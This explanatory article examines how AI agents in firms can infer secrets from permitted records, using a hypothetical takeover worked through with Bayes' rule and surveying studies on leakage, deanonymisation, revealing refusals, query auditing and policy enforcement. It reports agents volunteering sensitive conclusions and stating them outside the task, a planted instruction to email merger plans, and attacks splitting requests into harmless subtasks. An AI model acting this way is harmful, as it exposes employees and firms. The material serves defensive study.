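Ashby and colleagues list 11 kinds of information that people use to draw inferences. The closed-world assumption covers seven of them, including column names, statistics and the absence of data. It leaves out specialist knowledge, common knowledge, common sense and staff's understanding of what their records mean. Even in 1996, Ashby and colleagues expected an adversary to use a good deal of this knowledge.

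Suppose the order for the data room reads "VDR licence, 6 months". If nothing else in the firm's records connects that phrase with buying companies, a program limited to the records could not deduce the secret from the order. A language model can interpret the initials and explain why firms use virtual data rooms. With web search, it might also find that the owner of a competitor in Lyon wants to retire and is looking for a buyer.

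Human readers have always had outside knowledge, but few finance analysts know how lawyers run a takeover. An agent gives everyone who asks a passable version of that knowledge. The firm can't list all the knowledge in a model, and the web changes daily, so no check during indexing can cover all the outside information an agent could use.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that the database research still holds in principle, because an agent can deduce restricted facts by combining permitted lookups. But that research's methods don't transfer directly. They were designed for statistical questions about a fixed dataset, while a company's agent combines changing results from records, support tickets, messages and code.

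### The Lyon purchase by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much the fragments reveal together. The likelihood ratio of a fragment compares how often it would turn up if the firm were buying a competitor with how often it would turn up otherwise. Suppose 60% of firms that are secretly buying a competitor have a recent order for a data room, and 10% of other firms do. The ratio is then 60/10 = 6. Each fragment multiplies the odds:

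odds afterwards = odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × L₄

Suppose the analyst would have put the chance of a purchase at 1% before she asked her question, which means odds of 1 to 99. With invented but plausible ratios for the four fragments, the calculation goes like this:

| Fragment | Likelihood ratio | Probability from this fragment alone | Probability with the fragments above it |
|---|---|---|---|
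| Rooms for outside deal lawyers | 5 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Executives' travel to Lyon | 4 | 3.9% | 17% |
| Order for a data room | 6 | 5.7% | 55% |
| Hiring freeze | 3 | 2.9% | 78% |

The four ratios multiply to 360, so the odds rise to 360 to 99, a probability of about 78%. No fragment on its own raises the probability above 6%.

Hiding one record gives limited protection. If the deal team hides the trips, the other three fragments still raise the probability of a deal to 48%. Hiding the data room order instead, which has the highest ratio, leaves it at 38%. Hiding the trips may still be better, because the analyst might then suspect a deal but wouldn't know to look in Lyon.

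The result also depends on the analyst's initial estimate. An analyst who has read that a competitor is for sale might start at 10%, and the same four fragments would raise that to 98%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fragments are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether there is a purchase, seeing one fragment doesn't change the chance of seeing another. The Lyon fragments probably aren't independent in this way. A firm selling a division also needs outside lawyers and a data room, so even if the firm isn't buying anything, the lawyers' bookings make the order more likely. If that lowers the order's ratio from 6 to 2, the final probability is 55% instead of 78%.

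Dependence between fragments can also strengthen the evidence. If the executives travelled to Lyon in the same weeks as the lawyers, the timing is a further clue. If that clue doubles the combined weight of those two fragments, the final probability is 88%.

The calculation also leaves out how the agent found the fragments. An agent that searches 40,000 files for an explanation will probably find a few that fit a purchase even when there isn't one. The analyst should therefore give less weight to records that the agent picked because they fit. A wrong guess can still start a takeover rumour that unsettles staff and investors, so the firm has a reason to stop wrong answers as well as correct ones.

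### Harmless answers that combine

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether agents notice when their harmless answers can be combined to reveal a secret. They wrote 119 scenarios in which several agents each hold one table of data, and another agent questions them in turn. In one scenario, the questioner works out which employee took a company-funded flight to Honolulu by combining passenger lists, payment methods, personal details and approvals. The researchers also included questions that lead to something harmless, so an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything.

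Qwen3-32B always played the questioner. The table gives results for two of the three models that Patil and colleagues used as defenders. "Secrets kept" is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed, and "harmless" is the share of harmless scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B: secrets kept | Qwen3-32B: harmless | GPT-5: secrets kept | GPT-5: harmless |
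|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| List of dangerous combinations | 35.8% | 76.4% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| List and past questions | 29.8% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 64.0% |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% | 57.1% | 94.2% | 61.6% |
| Shared history, with a veto for every agent | 86.5% | 70.2% | 88.0% | 66.3% |

With reasoning only, the Qwen defenders kept 31.1% of the secrets, but the questioner also failed to get 31.1% of the harmless answers. The defenders apparently didn't distinguish secrets from harmless answers, and some secrets stayed hidden only because the questioning went wrong.

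The list of dangerous combinations is much like a compilation rule, and it barely helped Qwen. When the models also had the past questions, GPT-5 did far better and gave about as many harmless answers as before, but Qwen did no better. A firm therefore can't assume that a defence that worked with one model will work with another.

The shared history and veto protected most secrets and lost fewer harmless answers than estimating the questioner's intentions did. Patil and colleagues also paired each sensitive question with a harmless one and counted how often a defence handled both correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the shared history did best, at 61.8% of pairs.

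The questioner received a correct plan for each attack, so these results are close to a worst case. The data were also in tidy tables with matching ID numbers, while nothing in the Lyon records links a flight to a software order.

However, the analyst in the Lyon case wasn't attacking anyone. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on ordinary requests. In its example, an employee asks an agent to prepare an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search for "non-compete validity". It then mentions in the report, which goes to the employee's manager, that the employee may be looking for another job.

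On average, six models, including GPT-5.4, completed 98.0% of 1,000 invented tasks but revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate was 78.7% when the conclusion required results from two tools and 93.4% when it required five. Telling four of the models to report only what the task needed reduced their average disclosure rate from 89.4% to 87.1%. When these four reasoned at length first, the same instruction reduced it from 81.4% to 69.8%.

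These rates are so high partly because Qiao and colleagues put a piece of the secret in every tool result that the agent needed for its work. In one task, one tool returns a coded marker and another returns the legend that explains it, so the agent has to do little more than look up a code. The researchers warn against reading the results as an estimate of how often such leaks happen in practice. The results do show that an agent may volunteer a conclusion nobody asked for.

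### Identities from weak clues

Much of the evidence on inference concerns people's identities. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called InferLink, which uses 60 pairs of ten-record tables. In each pair, one table is anonymous and exactly one person appears in both. The test combines each pair with three different requests, for a total of 180 cases. The results table shows how often each model identified the person who appeared in both tables.

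| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| Ordinary analysis, with a privacy instruction | 5% | 0% | 7% |

The first row is the most relevant to the analyst's question, because the user hadn't asked for anyone's identity. Claude 4.5 still identified the person in about three-quarters of cases.

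The privacy instruction worked much better here than in the tests by Qiao and colleagues. This may be because a ban on identifying people is a clear rule, whereas deciding what a task needs takes judgment. The ban lowered the models' completion scores on the ordinary analyses by five to ten points. It cut Claude's score from 99% to 45% when the request was to find a particular person. Some of these requests are legitimate, for instance when a shop suspects a customer of posting fake reviews.

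Ko and colleagues also repeated a 2008 attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave agents a few of a person's ratings, with some scores and dates slightly wrong, and asked them to find the matching record among 1,000. Given two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time. The original method, which experts had designed for this task, succeeded 56.0% to 60.2% of the time, and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time.

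In the Netflix test, the agents had no web access and the answer was always in the file. The researchers then gave a web-connected agent 40 anonymous search histories that AOL had published in 2006. It identified ten of the people, and the researchers confirmed each one from public evidence. They had picked histories with many clues, so ten out of 40 isn't a typical rate.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how cheap such work has become. Their system started with the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists and searched the web to find or deduce as much as it could about them.

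| | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| System with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| System with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Each profile cost less than $3 with Gemini. In a second test, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts. The system deduced one volunteer's weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth from posts about cafes and restaurants. Instructions telling the models to refuse privacy-invading work blocked almost nothing, because the system split the job into routine steps such as scoring and extracting text.

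Many of the facts were career details and achievements that the system only had to collect, and scholars publish more about themselves than most people do. The count is therefore better evidence that the system can search easily than that it can deduce well. Easy searching is still enough to weaken the closed-world assumption, because a rival could add profiles of the firm's executives to what it already knows.

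### Tests on company documents

Some of these results apply quite directly to company secrets. A codename works like an anonymous record. If the deal team's budget calls the target Project Heron but lists the target's headcount and sales, an agent could try to identify the company by comparing those figures with public company accounts, much as GPT-5 matched the film ratings.

Deducing that a firm is planning a purchase is harder than linking two records of the same person. Those records share dates and habits, but a secret plan has no public counterpart to match until the firm announces it. However, an agent inside the firm has better fragments to work from than anyone searching the web.

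Tests on workplace data are more relevant, but the companies are invented. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simulated office tasks and found the high violation rates that Silverlock cites. The agents retrieved sensitive items, such as internal drafts and personal data, and had to leave them out of a message. The researchers generated each sensitive item as a complete piece of information, so the test measures direct disclosure. An agent could pass it and still deduce the Lyon purchase.

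*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tests a closer case, using 1,001 research tasks, most of which required an agent to alternate between a company's private files and the web. A second model saw only the agent's web searches, as a search provider might, and tried to work out private facts from them. In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at Lee's Market, a grocery chain. It then makes an unrelated search that includes the figure 15%. The observer can conclude that the chain's online traffic grew by 15%.

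The observer got at least one private fact wholly or partly right in 34.0% of tasks when the agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Training that model to complete more research tasks raised the rate to 51.8%, partly because it searched more. When the training also penalised leaks, the rate fell to 6.5%. The model still completed 58.1% of the tasks, up from 48.7% before any training.

How much the searches reveal also depends on which model reads them. Gurung and colleagues compared their usual observer, StepFun 3.5 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.7 on 100 of the tasks. For the model trained to avoid leaks, the leak rate was 7.3% with StepFun as the observer and 14.3% with Opus. A firm that tests its agent against today's models may therefore underestimate what a later model could deduce from the same logs.

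The study has real limits. It covers three invented companies, the observer sees every search in order, and in part of the test the observer also sees the private questions it has to answer. But the study exposes a risk that also applies to the Lyon case, which is that an agent searching the web for outside knowledge also reveals clues about the firm. If the agent looks up companies in Lyon to explain a hiring freeze, the search provider learns that the firm is interested in companies there.

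A firm could get better evidence by restoring its finance records to a month before it announced a past acquisition, having an agent answer ordinary questions from them, and counting how often the agent mentions the deal. It would have to choose an acquisition that isn't in the model's training data, or change the names. It should also test months without a deal, to count how often the agent mentions one that didn't exist.

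### Answers that depend on a hidden value

An agent can also reveal a secret through its choice between two permitted answers. In an example from *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), Alice may see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks an agent to return her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and Bob's if he doesn't. She is allowed to read either number, but if she gets her own salary, she learns that Charlie earns more than $100,000.

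Here the agent has read the restricted value and its answer depends on it, so this isn't inference in the strict sense. In the Lyon case, the agent read only permitted records. A rule that combines the labels of all the inputs can therefore stop Alice but not the analyst. Karthikeyan and colleagues apply such a rule. Because Charlie's salary contributed to the choice, the software encrypts the answer so that Alice can't decrypt it.

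However, the rule is too strict for ordinary statistics. If an average includes 500 salaries, only someone entitled to see all 500 may read it, which defeats the purpose of publishing an average. Karthikeyan and colleagues allow exceptions for particular calculations. Someone approves a tool in advance that computes, for example, average revenue in an industry, and the tool's results have their own rule about who may read them.

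In tests on 914 invented scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84%, and the software protected the private data in all of them. That is a strong result for data with correct policies attached. But an approved tool can still let someone deduce restricted facts. Marc's salary was deduced from two averages that a manager was allowed to request, and a tool that approves each average separately wouldn't prevent that.

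### Refusals and missing results

Refusing to answer doesn't always protect a secret. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 trials in which a model already had a protected value in its context and a user tried to extract it. The value appeared in 52 final answers. In 27 of those, the model quoted the value while refusing the request.

A refusal can reveal restricted information without quoting it, so software that checks for quoted values can miss the leak. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), some models repeated a list of short strings but left out the one that matched part of a secret code, explaining that it was confidential. This confirmed the string to anyone who had guessed it.

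Bayes' rule also applies to refusals. Suppose the agent refuses 90% of questions about a company that the firm is secretly buying, but only 1% of questions about other companies. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 90 and would raise a 1% suspicion to 48%, as much as the lawyers' bookings, the data room order and the hiring freeze combined. If the agent gives the same refusal to every question about possible purchases, the ratio is 1 and the refusal reveals nothing. Press offices follow this policy when they decline to comment on all takeover rumours.

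*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's stored records. A reply such as "I have records that you are not authorised to view" confirms that the records exist. For sensitive subjects, the software should therefore show an identical reply whether the agent has withheld something or found nothing. People who need the records may then never ask for them, so a firm could add the same contact address to every such reply.

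Search results can reveal hidden records too. Suppose a search fetches ten passages about Lyon and then removes the seven that the analyst may not read. If her other searches always return ten, she can tell that something is missing. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that an attacker who can run varied queries may also learn a good deal about what the hidden records say. It describes filtering after the search as fundamentally flawed for systems that allow such queries. This leak is a more serious objection than the loss of useful results that Arceo and Narsing measured.

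The order of search results can reveal restricted information even when the number of results doesn't. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that ranked everyone's stored items together before applying permissions. Items that one user, Alice, couldn't see still affected the ranking of those she could, so her results revealed that another user, Bob, had stored something related. The developers fixed this by applying permissions before ranking, then confirmed that Alice's results and scores were identical whether or not Bob's items were in the system.

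Restricting a record late can also give a secret away. Ashby and colleagues note that people draw inferences from, among other things, data that disappears or moves to a higher label. If the trips to Lyon are in the travel system on Monday and gone by Wednesday, an analyst who notices will conclude that someone considers them sensitive. Hiding executives' destinations therefore works best if the firm makes it a standing rule before it has a deal to protect.

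## Controls that watch the whole history of questions

An analyst can piece together the Lyon purchase even if no single answer would worry a reviewer. On Monday she asks why hiring has stopped, on Tuesday why the firm ordered a virtual data room, on Wednesday which outside lawyers have booked rooms, and on Thursday where the executives have been travelling. If she starts a new conversation each time, every answer draws on one record she is allowed to read, and a check of that answer finds nothing wrong. To detect the pattern, the software needs a rule that covers everything she has received. The Chinese Wall is such a rule, but applying it only requires knowing which company each file concerns.

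A request can also be split inside the agent. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless but together violate a firm's policy. The attack had a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios.

### Which fragment to hide

The simplest control, Lin's method of restricting at least one item in every dangerous set, works without a history.

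Ashby and colleagues give an example with four dangerous sets: {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}. Hiding F breaks up the last three, and hiding either A or C breaks up the first. The other eight items can stay open. If most people need A and F, the owner could instead open those two and hide the other eight.

Suppose the deal team in the Lyon case will let an analyst infer at most a 20% chance of a purchase. With the likelihood ratios used earlier and a starting suspicion of 1%, hiding any single fragment still leaves the inferred chance between 38% and 55%, so the team has to hide two.

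| Hidden from finance | Chance inferred from the rest | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Data room order | 38% | The clerk who matches invoices to orders |
| Data room order and hiring freeze | 17% | The clerk, and everyone who budgets for salaries |
| Data room order and executives' destinations | 13% | The clerk, and staff who check travel claims |
| Data room order and lawyers' bookings | 11% | The clerk, and staff who charge rooms to departments |

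The order and the destinations are the best pair to hide. Hiding the bookings instead would lower the chance by another two points, but the trips would still point to Lyon. Hiding the order and the destinations also causes little disruption, because finance can still see the price of each flight and the deal team can admit one clerk to the compartment to handle the invoice.

If someone finds an unlisted translator's invoice with a likelihood ratio of 5, the chance rises from 13% to 43%. The firm also can't hide what it has already published or must disclose by law.

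Choosing what to hide is harder in a large database. Ashby and colleagues report a proof that, for one common kind of link between fields, keeping as much data open as possible is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly.

### Counting what each person has received

When every fragment has to stay accessible, the firm can count how many each person has seen. Ashby and colleagues describe a method by Motro, Marks and Jajodia that sets a threshold for each sensitive subject and records which entries each person has seen, so that a repeated entry counts only once. The method also covers equivalent questions. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a limit on listing the people in the building also applies to listing the people in the division.

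A limit for each person does little against a group. Suppose the software blocks anyone who asks for a fiftieth entry in the agency's 1,000-entry telephone book. Twenty people who each stop at 49 can gather

20 × 49 = 980

entries, or 98% of the book. If the agency applied the limit to all 20 together, each could look up only two or three numbers. Ashby and colleagues call collusion a difficult threat that checking each user's history doesn't address.

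The firm also has to decide which passages count as received. If the software counts every passage the agent reads, the analyst will reach the limit after a question or two. If it counts only the passages the answer cites, it misses any others that influenced the answer.

A compilation rule is more precise than a count. The deal team could allow people outside the compartment to receive any two of the four Lyon records but never a third. This would stop the analyst on Wednesday, even though she started a new conversation each day. But two analysts could still collect two records each and compare them.

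The software also has to recognise copies of the same fact. A trip to Lyon, for example, may appear in the travel system, a calendar, an expense claim and an email to a hotel. The method of Motro and colleagues handles only simple queries on a single table. In the tests by Patil and colleagues, language models judged the shared history. A language model could match copies in a similar way, but it would sometimes miss one.

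The refusal is also a clue, because an analyst who gets two records but not the third may conclude that the three belong together.

### When a refusal gives away the answer

Researchers who study statistical databases address this problem with query auditing. Before the database answers a question, a program called an auditor checks whether the new answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a protected value. An auditor could have protected Marc's salary by refusing to give the second of the two averages.

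Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Put in terms of bonuses, it goes like this:

1. A manager asks for the total of three people's bonuses, and the database answers €15,000.
2. The manager asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses.
3. If the largest were €7,000, the answer would show that someone received €7,000 but not who. The answer gives away a particular person's bonus only if all three are equal.
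4. The manager concludes that each person received €5,000.

The auditor looked at the true answer, saw that it would reveal the bonuses, and revealed them by refusing.

A refusal can even expose someone the refused question wasn't about. Suppose bonuses range from €0 to €100,000, and the auditor refuses any answer that narrows a bonus down to a range of €1,000 or less. It refuses to give the total for Ana and Ben, so their bonuses must either both be within €1,000 of €0 or both be within €1,000 of €100,000. It then reports that Ben and Chloe received €50,000 together. Ben's bonus can't be near €100,000, so he and Ana received at most €1,000 each, and Chloe received between €49,000 and €50,000. The auditor gave the second total because it took into account its past answers but not its past refusal.

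*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a way to keep refusals from leaking data. A simulatable auditor uses only what the user already knows (the past questions, the past answers and the new question) to decide whether to answer. It doesn't use the true answer, so the user could have predicted a refusal and learns nothing about the data from it.

In the first example, this auditor checks whether any three bonuses that add up to €15,000 would make the second answer dangerous. Three equal bonuses would, so it refuses every time, even when the real bonuses are €2,000, €4,000 and €9,000. This makes it safe, but it also refuses many harmless questions. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another method that keeps refusals from leaking information and handles sums, maximums, minimums and deviations together.

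An auditor also has to account for what the user already knows. Suppose a manager learns three things about a secret list of layoffs: exactly one of Ana, Ben and Chloe is on it, exactly one of Ben and Dev is, and exactly one of Ana and Dev is. If Dev weren't on the list, both Ana and Ben would be, which contradicts the first answer. So Dev and Chloe are on the list. Shmatikov uses the same three constraints, written as equations, to show that an auditor misses this kind of disclosure if it lets the unknowns be any number, because the equations then have many solutions. The manager knows that each person is either on the list or off it, which leaves only one solution.

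An agent's answers are rarely equations, so no auditor can list everything that an answer to "Why has hiring stopped?" might reveal. But the firm can still follow the principle of simulatable auditing by basing the decision to refuse only on the question and the history, not on what the search has just found.

### A budget for statistics

Differential privacy adds random noise to answers instead of refusing to give them. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, in *Auditing Private Prediction*, describe it as a theoretical upper bound on how much an algorithm can leak. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results. A calculation M is differentially private if

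P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε is the privacy budget that the answer uses. In Bayes' rule, e^ε is the largest likelihood ratio an answer can have as evidence about one person's record. With ε = 0.1, this maximum ratio is about 1.11.

Under basic composition, the budgets of successive answers add up. Twenty answers at 0.1 use

20 × 0.1 = 2.0

and together they have a likelihood ratio of at most e² ≈ 7.4. They could raise a 1% suspicion about someone's record to no more than 7%. This holds even if 20 people pool their answers, provided that the firm charges all their questions to one budget. If each of the 20 had a separate budget of 2.0, the total would be 40, and the guarantee would mean almost nothing.

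The method suits counts and averages over many people. At a budget of 0.1, the usual noise changes a count by about 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters in a firm of 3,000, but it makes a count useless for a team of ten. When the budget runs out, the firm has to stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee.

Differential privacy offers no comparable guarantee for a free-text answer from named documents. It requires the answer to stay almost the same if one record changes, but an answer to "What does the hiring notice say?" should change as much as the notice does. The evidence for the Lyon purchase is also spread over several systems rather than contained in one person's record.

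A firm can still attack its own agent and measure what leaks. Chadha and colleagues note that such tests give a practical lower bound on leakage, so the agent may leak more than the tests find.

### Rules over a graph of sources

For written answers, the firm can record which sources fed each result and apply rules to the whole chain. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, built a system called PCAS that does this. It stores every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the events that depend on it. When an agent tries to act, PCAS follows the arrows backwards and collects everything that led to the action:

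slice(a) = all events with a path to action a

An ordinary program then checks the action and its slice against the firm's rules. The rules are written in a language based on Datalog, which can follow chains of any length and always finishes its calculation. If a rule forbids the action, PCAS blocks it and returns the reason to the agent.

The deal team could write a rule that blocks an answer to anyone outside the Lyon compartment if the answer's slice contains both the data room order and a lawyer's booking. The rule would work even if one agent read the order, another read the booking and a third wrote the answer. But the analyst's four conversations would form four unconnected graphs. To connect them, the firm would have to record that each question she asked depends on the answer she received before it.

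Palumbo and colleagues compared agents that had the rules only in their instructions with agents under PCAS.

| Test | Rules in the instructions | Rules enforced by PCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: trials passed | 43 of 90 (48%) | 84 of 90 (93%) |
| Secret files: successful attacks | 5 of 5 | 0 of 15 |
| Drug safety: unauthorised database accesses | 42 | 0 |

The widely cited rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93% comes from the first row. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each tried six airline and shop tasks five times. In one task, a customer who had booked a flight by accident tried to cancel it by claiming a change of plans. In another, the agent had to use the original payment method for a changed order. The researchers chose tasks likely to provoke violations, so 48% isn't a typical rate for customer service.

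The figures also measure more than compliance, because a trial could fail without breaking a rule. All six failures under PCAS were reasoning errors by GPT-5.2, such as leaving a passenger out of a booking. On one task, GPT-5.2 made the same number of errors with and without PCAS, which had nothing to block. PCAS increased the average running time by about 20% but slightly reduced the cost, because the agents no longer had to read a 2,000-word policy.

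The second test more closely resembles protecting a firm's secrets. An assistant running on GPT-4.1-mini could read files at four levels and send email. A planted instruction told it to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. A warning in the assistant's instructions failed every time, while each of three sets of rules stopped all five attempts. Two of the sets were versions of Bell-LaPadula. The third let the agent read everything but blocked outside email once its history contained both untrusted and sensitive material. This is a forbidden combination enforced over a graph. In every trial, the agent could still send a legitimate report to a colleague. The test was small, covering one attack and one fairly weak model.

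In the third test, agents researching drug side effects had to get approval before querying a database of patient reports. PCAS could check that the approval came before the query and was for the same agent.

None of these tests measured whether harmless records together revealed a secret. Tallam cites the 93% figure when discussing how to control such inferences, but the airline and shop rules provide no evidence about controlling them. PCAS guarantees only that agents follow the rules someone has written. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules with help from an AI coding tool and checked them by hand. They deferred the question of whether a policy is complete to later work.

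A graph can also handle uncertain labels. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns each starting fact in such a graph a probability and uses these probabilities to calculate how likely a result is to be sensitive. A firm could then withhold an answer that was probably sensitive, even if no source had a definite label.

### Permission along a chain of agents

Tallam calls the wider problem authorization propagation, which means keeping permissions valid while agents fetch data, delegate tasks and combine results. Its three parts are aggregation and inference, how much authority passes from one agent to the next, and what happens if a permission changes during the work.

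In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could affect a company's valuation. The agents are allowed to read the deal room, but not a memo in a restricted workspace about a possible further liability. They can properly give the analyst a partial summary, but they would mislead her if they presented it as complete. A check on each file wouldn't catch that.

Changing an agent's permissions while it works is hard because agents act so quickly. If an agent makes ten lookups a second and its permission lasts for a minute, it could make up to 600 lookups after someone decides to revoke its access. A permission that allows only 50 uses would limit it to 50 lookups. Tallam cites an analysis in which limits of this kind reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120.

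Tallam also found failures that involved no attacker in a company's working AI platform. When the software couldn't connect a user's session to a particular workspace, it gave the user wider access instead of stopping. The developers fixed this by making the request fail. A control that relies on the history of questions has the same weakness. If the software can't load what the analyst has already received, it should treat the history as unknown, not empty.

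### Reviewing the logs afterwards

A firm can also let the agent answer and look for patterns in the logs later. This avoids leaks through refusals, and people who know someone reviews the logs may be less tempted to collect fragments. *The Enterprise AI Governance Layer as a Control Plane* (Sure, 2026), which introduced AGL-1, lists what a firm should record at each retrieval: the query, the user or agent, the access decision and the reason for it, and the identity and version of each source.

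Ashby and colleagues were unenthusiastic about such reviews in 1996. They noted that a review detects a collection after someone has assembled it, and that the tools were slow and difficult to use. They also thought an administrator would probably miss anything subtle, and an adversary could avoid attention by collecting slowly.

Software has weakened the second and third objections. If 3,000 employees each ask ten questions a day and the agent reads 40 passages for each question, the log grows by 1.2 million entries a day. Nobody could read them all, but a program can quickly find everyone who received three of the four Lyon records.

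False alarms are harder to avoid when the firm searches for suspicious behaviour in general. If one employee in 3,000 is collecting secrets and a program wrongly flags 1% of the others, investigators get about 30 innocent names along with the guilty one.

Logs are most useful once the firm knows something has leaked. If a rumour about Lyon starts, the deal team can see who received which fragments, and a source graph can show which later answers drew on them. The team can then warn the recipients or bring the announcement forward, though it can't undo the disclosure.

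### What a history reveals

Every control that relies on a history of questions must store that history, which is itself sensitive. The deal team's questions would reveal the purchase more clearly than the four fragments do, so the log needs the Lyon label too. Anyone who reviews the whole log must be admitted to every compartment, and few people in the firm would be.

The log also records what employees wanted to know. Someone may ask about sick leave, the notice period in her contract or how to complain about her manager. If she expects her manager to see the question, she may not ask it. That harms her and deprives the firm of questions it would want people to ask.

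Restricting access to the log may not be enough. Fernández Anta, Milani and colleagues (2025) study how to record who has read a piece of data, and they point out that people other than auditors may learn who has read it. An agent could leak this information by telling the analyst that a colleague asked the same question last week.

A firm can reduce these drawbacks by storing only the identity of each source, not the wording of questions. For a combination rule, it needs to track only the records on the rule's list. It can also delete entries after a fixed time, but if that time is 30 days, someone who collects one Lyon record every five weeks will never break the rule. For the Lyon compartment, it makes sense to keep entries until the firm announces the purchase.

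### Whether a general solution is possible

Ashby and colleagues report that a general solution to the inference problem "is not possible" because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. Thirty years later, Tallam makes the much weaker claim that the problem is "genuinely unsolved in the general case". The earlier claim needs a qualification, because a firm could prevent all such inferences by letting only people cleared for everything use the system. A general solution seems impossible only if the data must remain useful to everyone else.

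Outside knowledge is a good reason, except when both the evidence and the secret are in the database. Ashby and colleagues describe an argument by Marks for this case. If the evidence proved the secret, the secret would be true wherever the evidence appeared, so a program can look for a counterexample without knowing how anyone might reason. For instance, if the firm once ordered a data room without buying a company, such an order can't prove a purchase. But the order can still make a purchase likely, which is enough for the analyst.

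It is harder to prove that a person can't work out a secret by reasoning. Ashby and colleagues cite a result that, for most systems of logic worth studying, a program can confirm that a secret follows from known facts but may run forever if the secret doesn't follow. A firm can avoid this by using a limited language such as Datalog, in which the program always finishes but finds only the inferences that its rules describe.

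Tallam gives three reasons why agents make the problem harder. Nobody has formally specified how a neural network combines its sources, the agent chooses those sources as it works, and the user may not know which ones it used. Each of these difficulties has at least a partial remedy. The firm can assume that an answer reveals everything in the agent's context, check the sources at each step and record them in a graph.

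Even with those remedies, the firm still doesn't know what the analyst already knows or how strong a suspicion it should tolerate. It can estimate what the analyst knows, but the estimate will be wrong for some people. For example, an analyst who starts with a suspicion of 10% instead of 1% would reach 63% even with the data room order and the destinations hidden.
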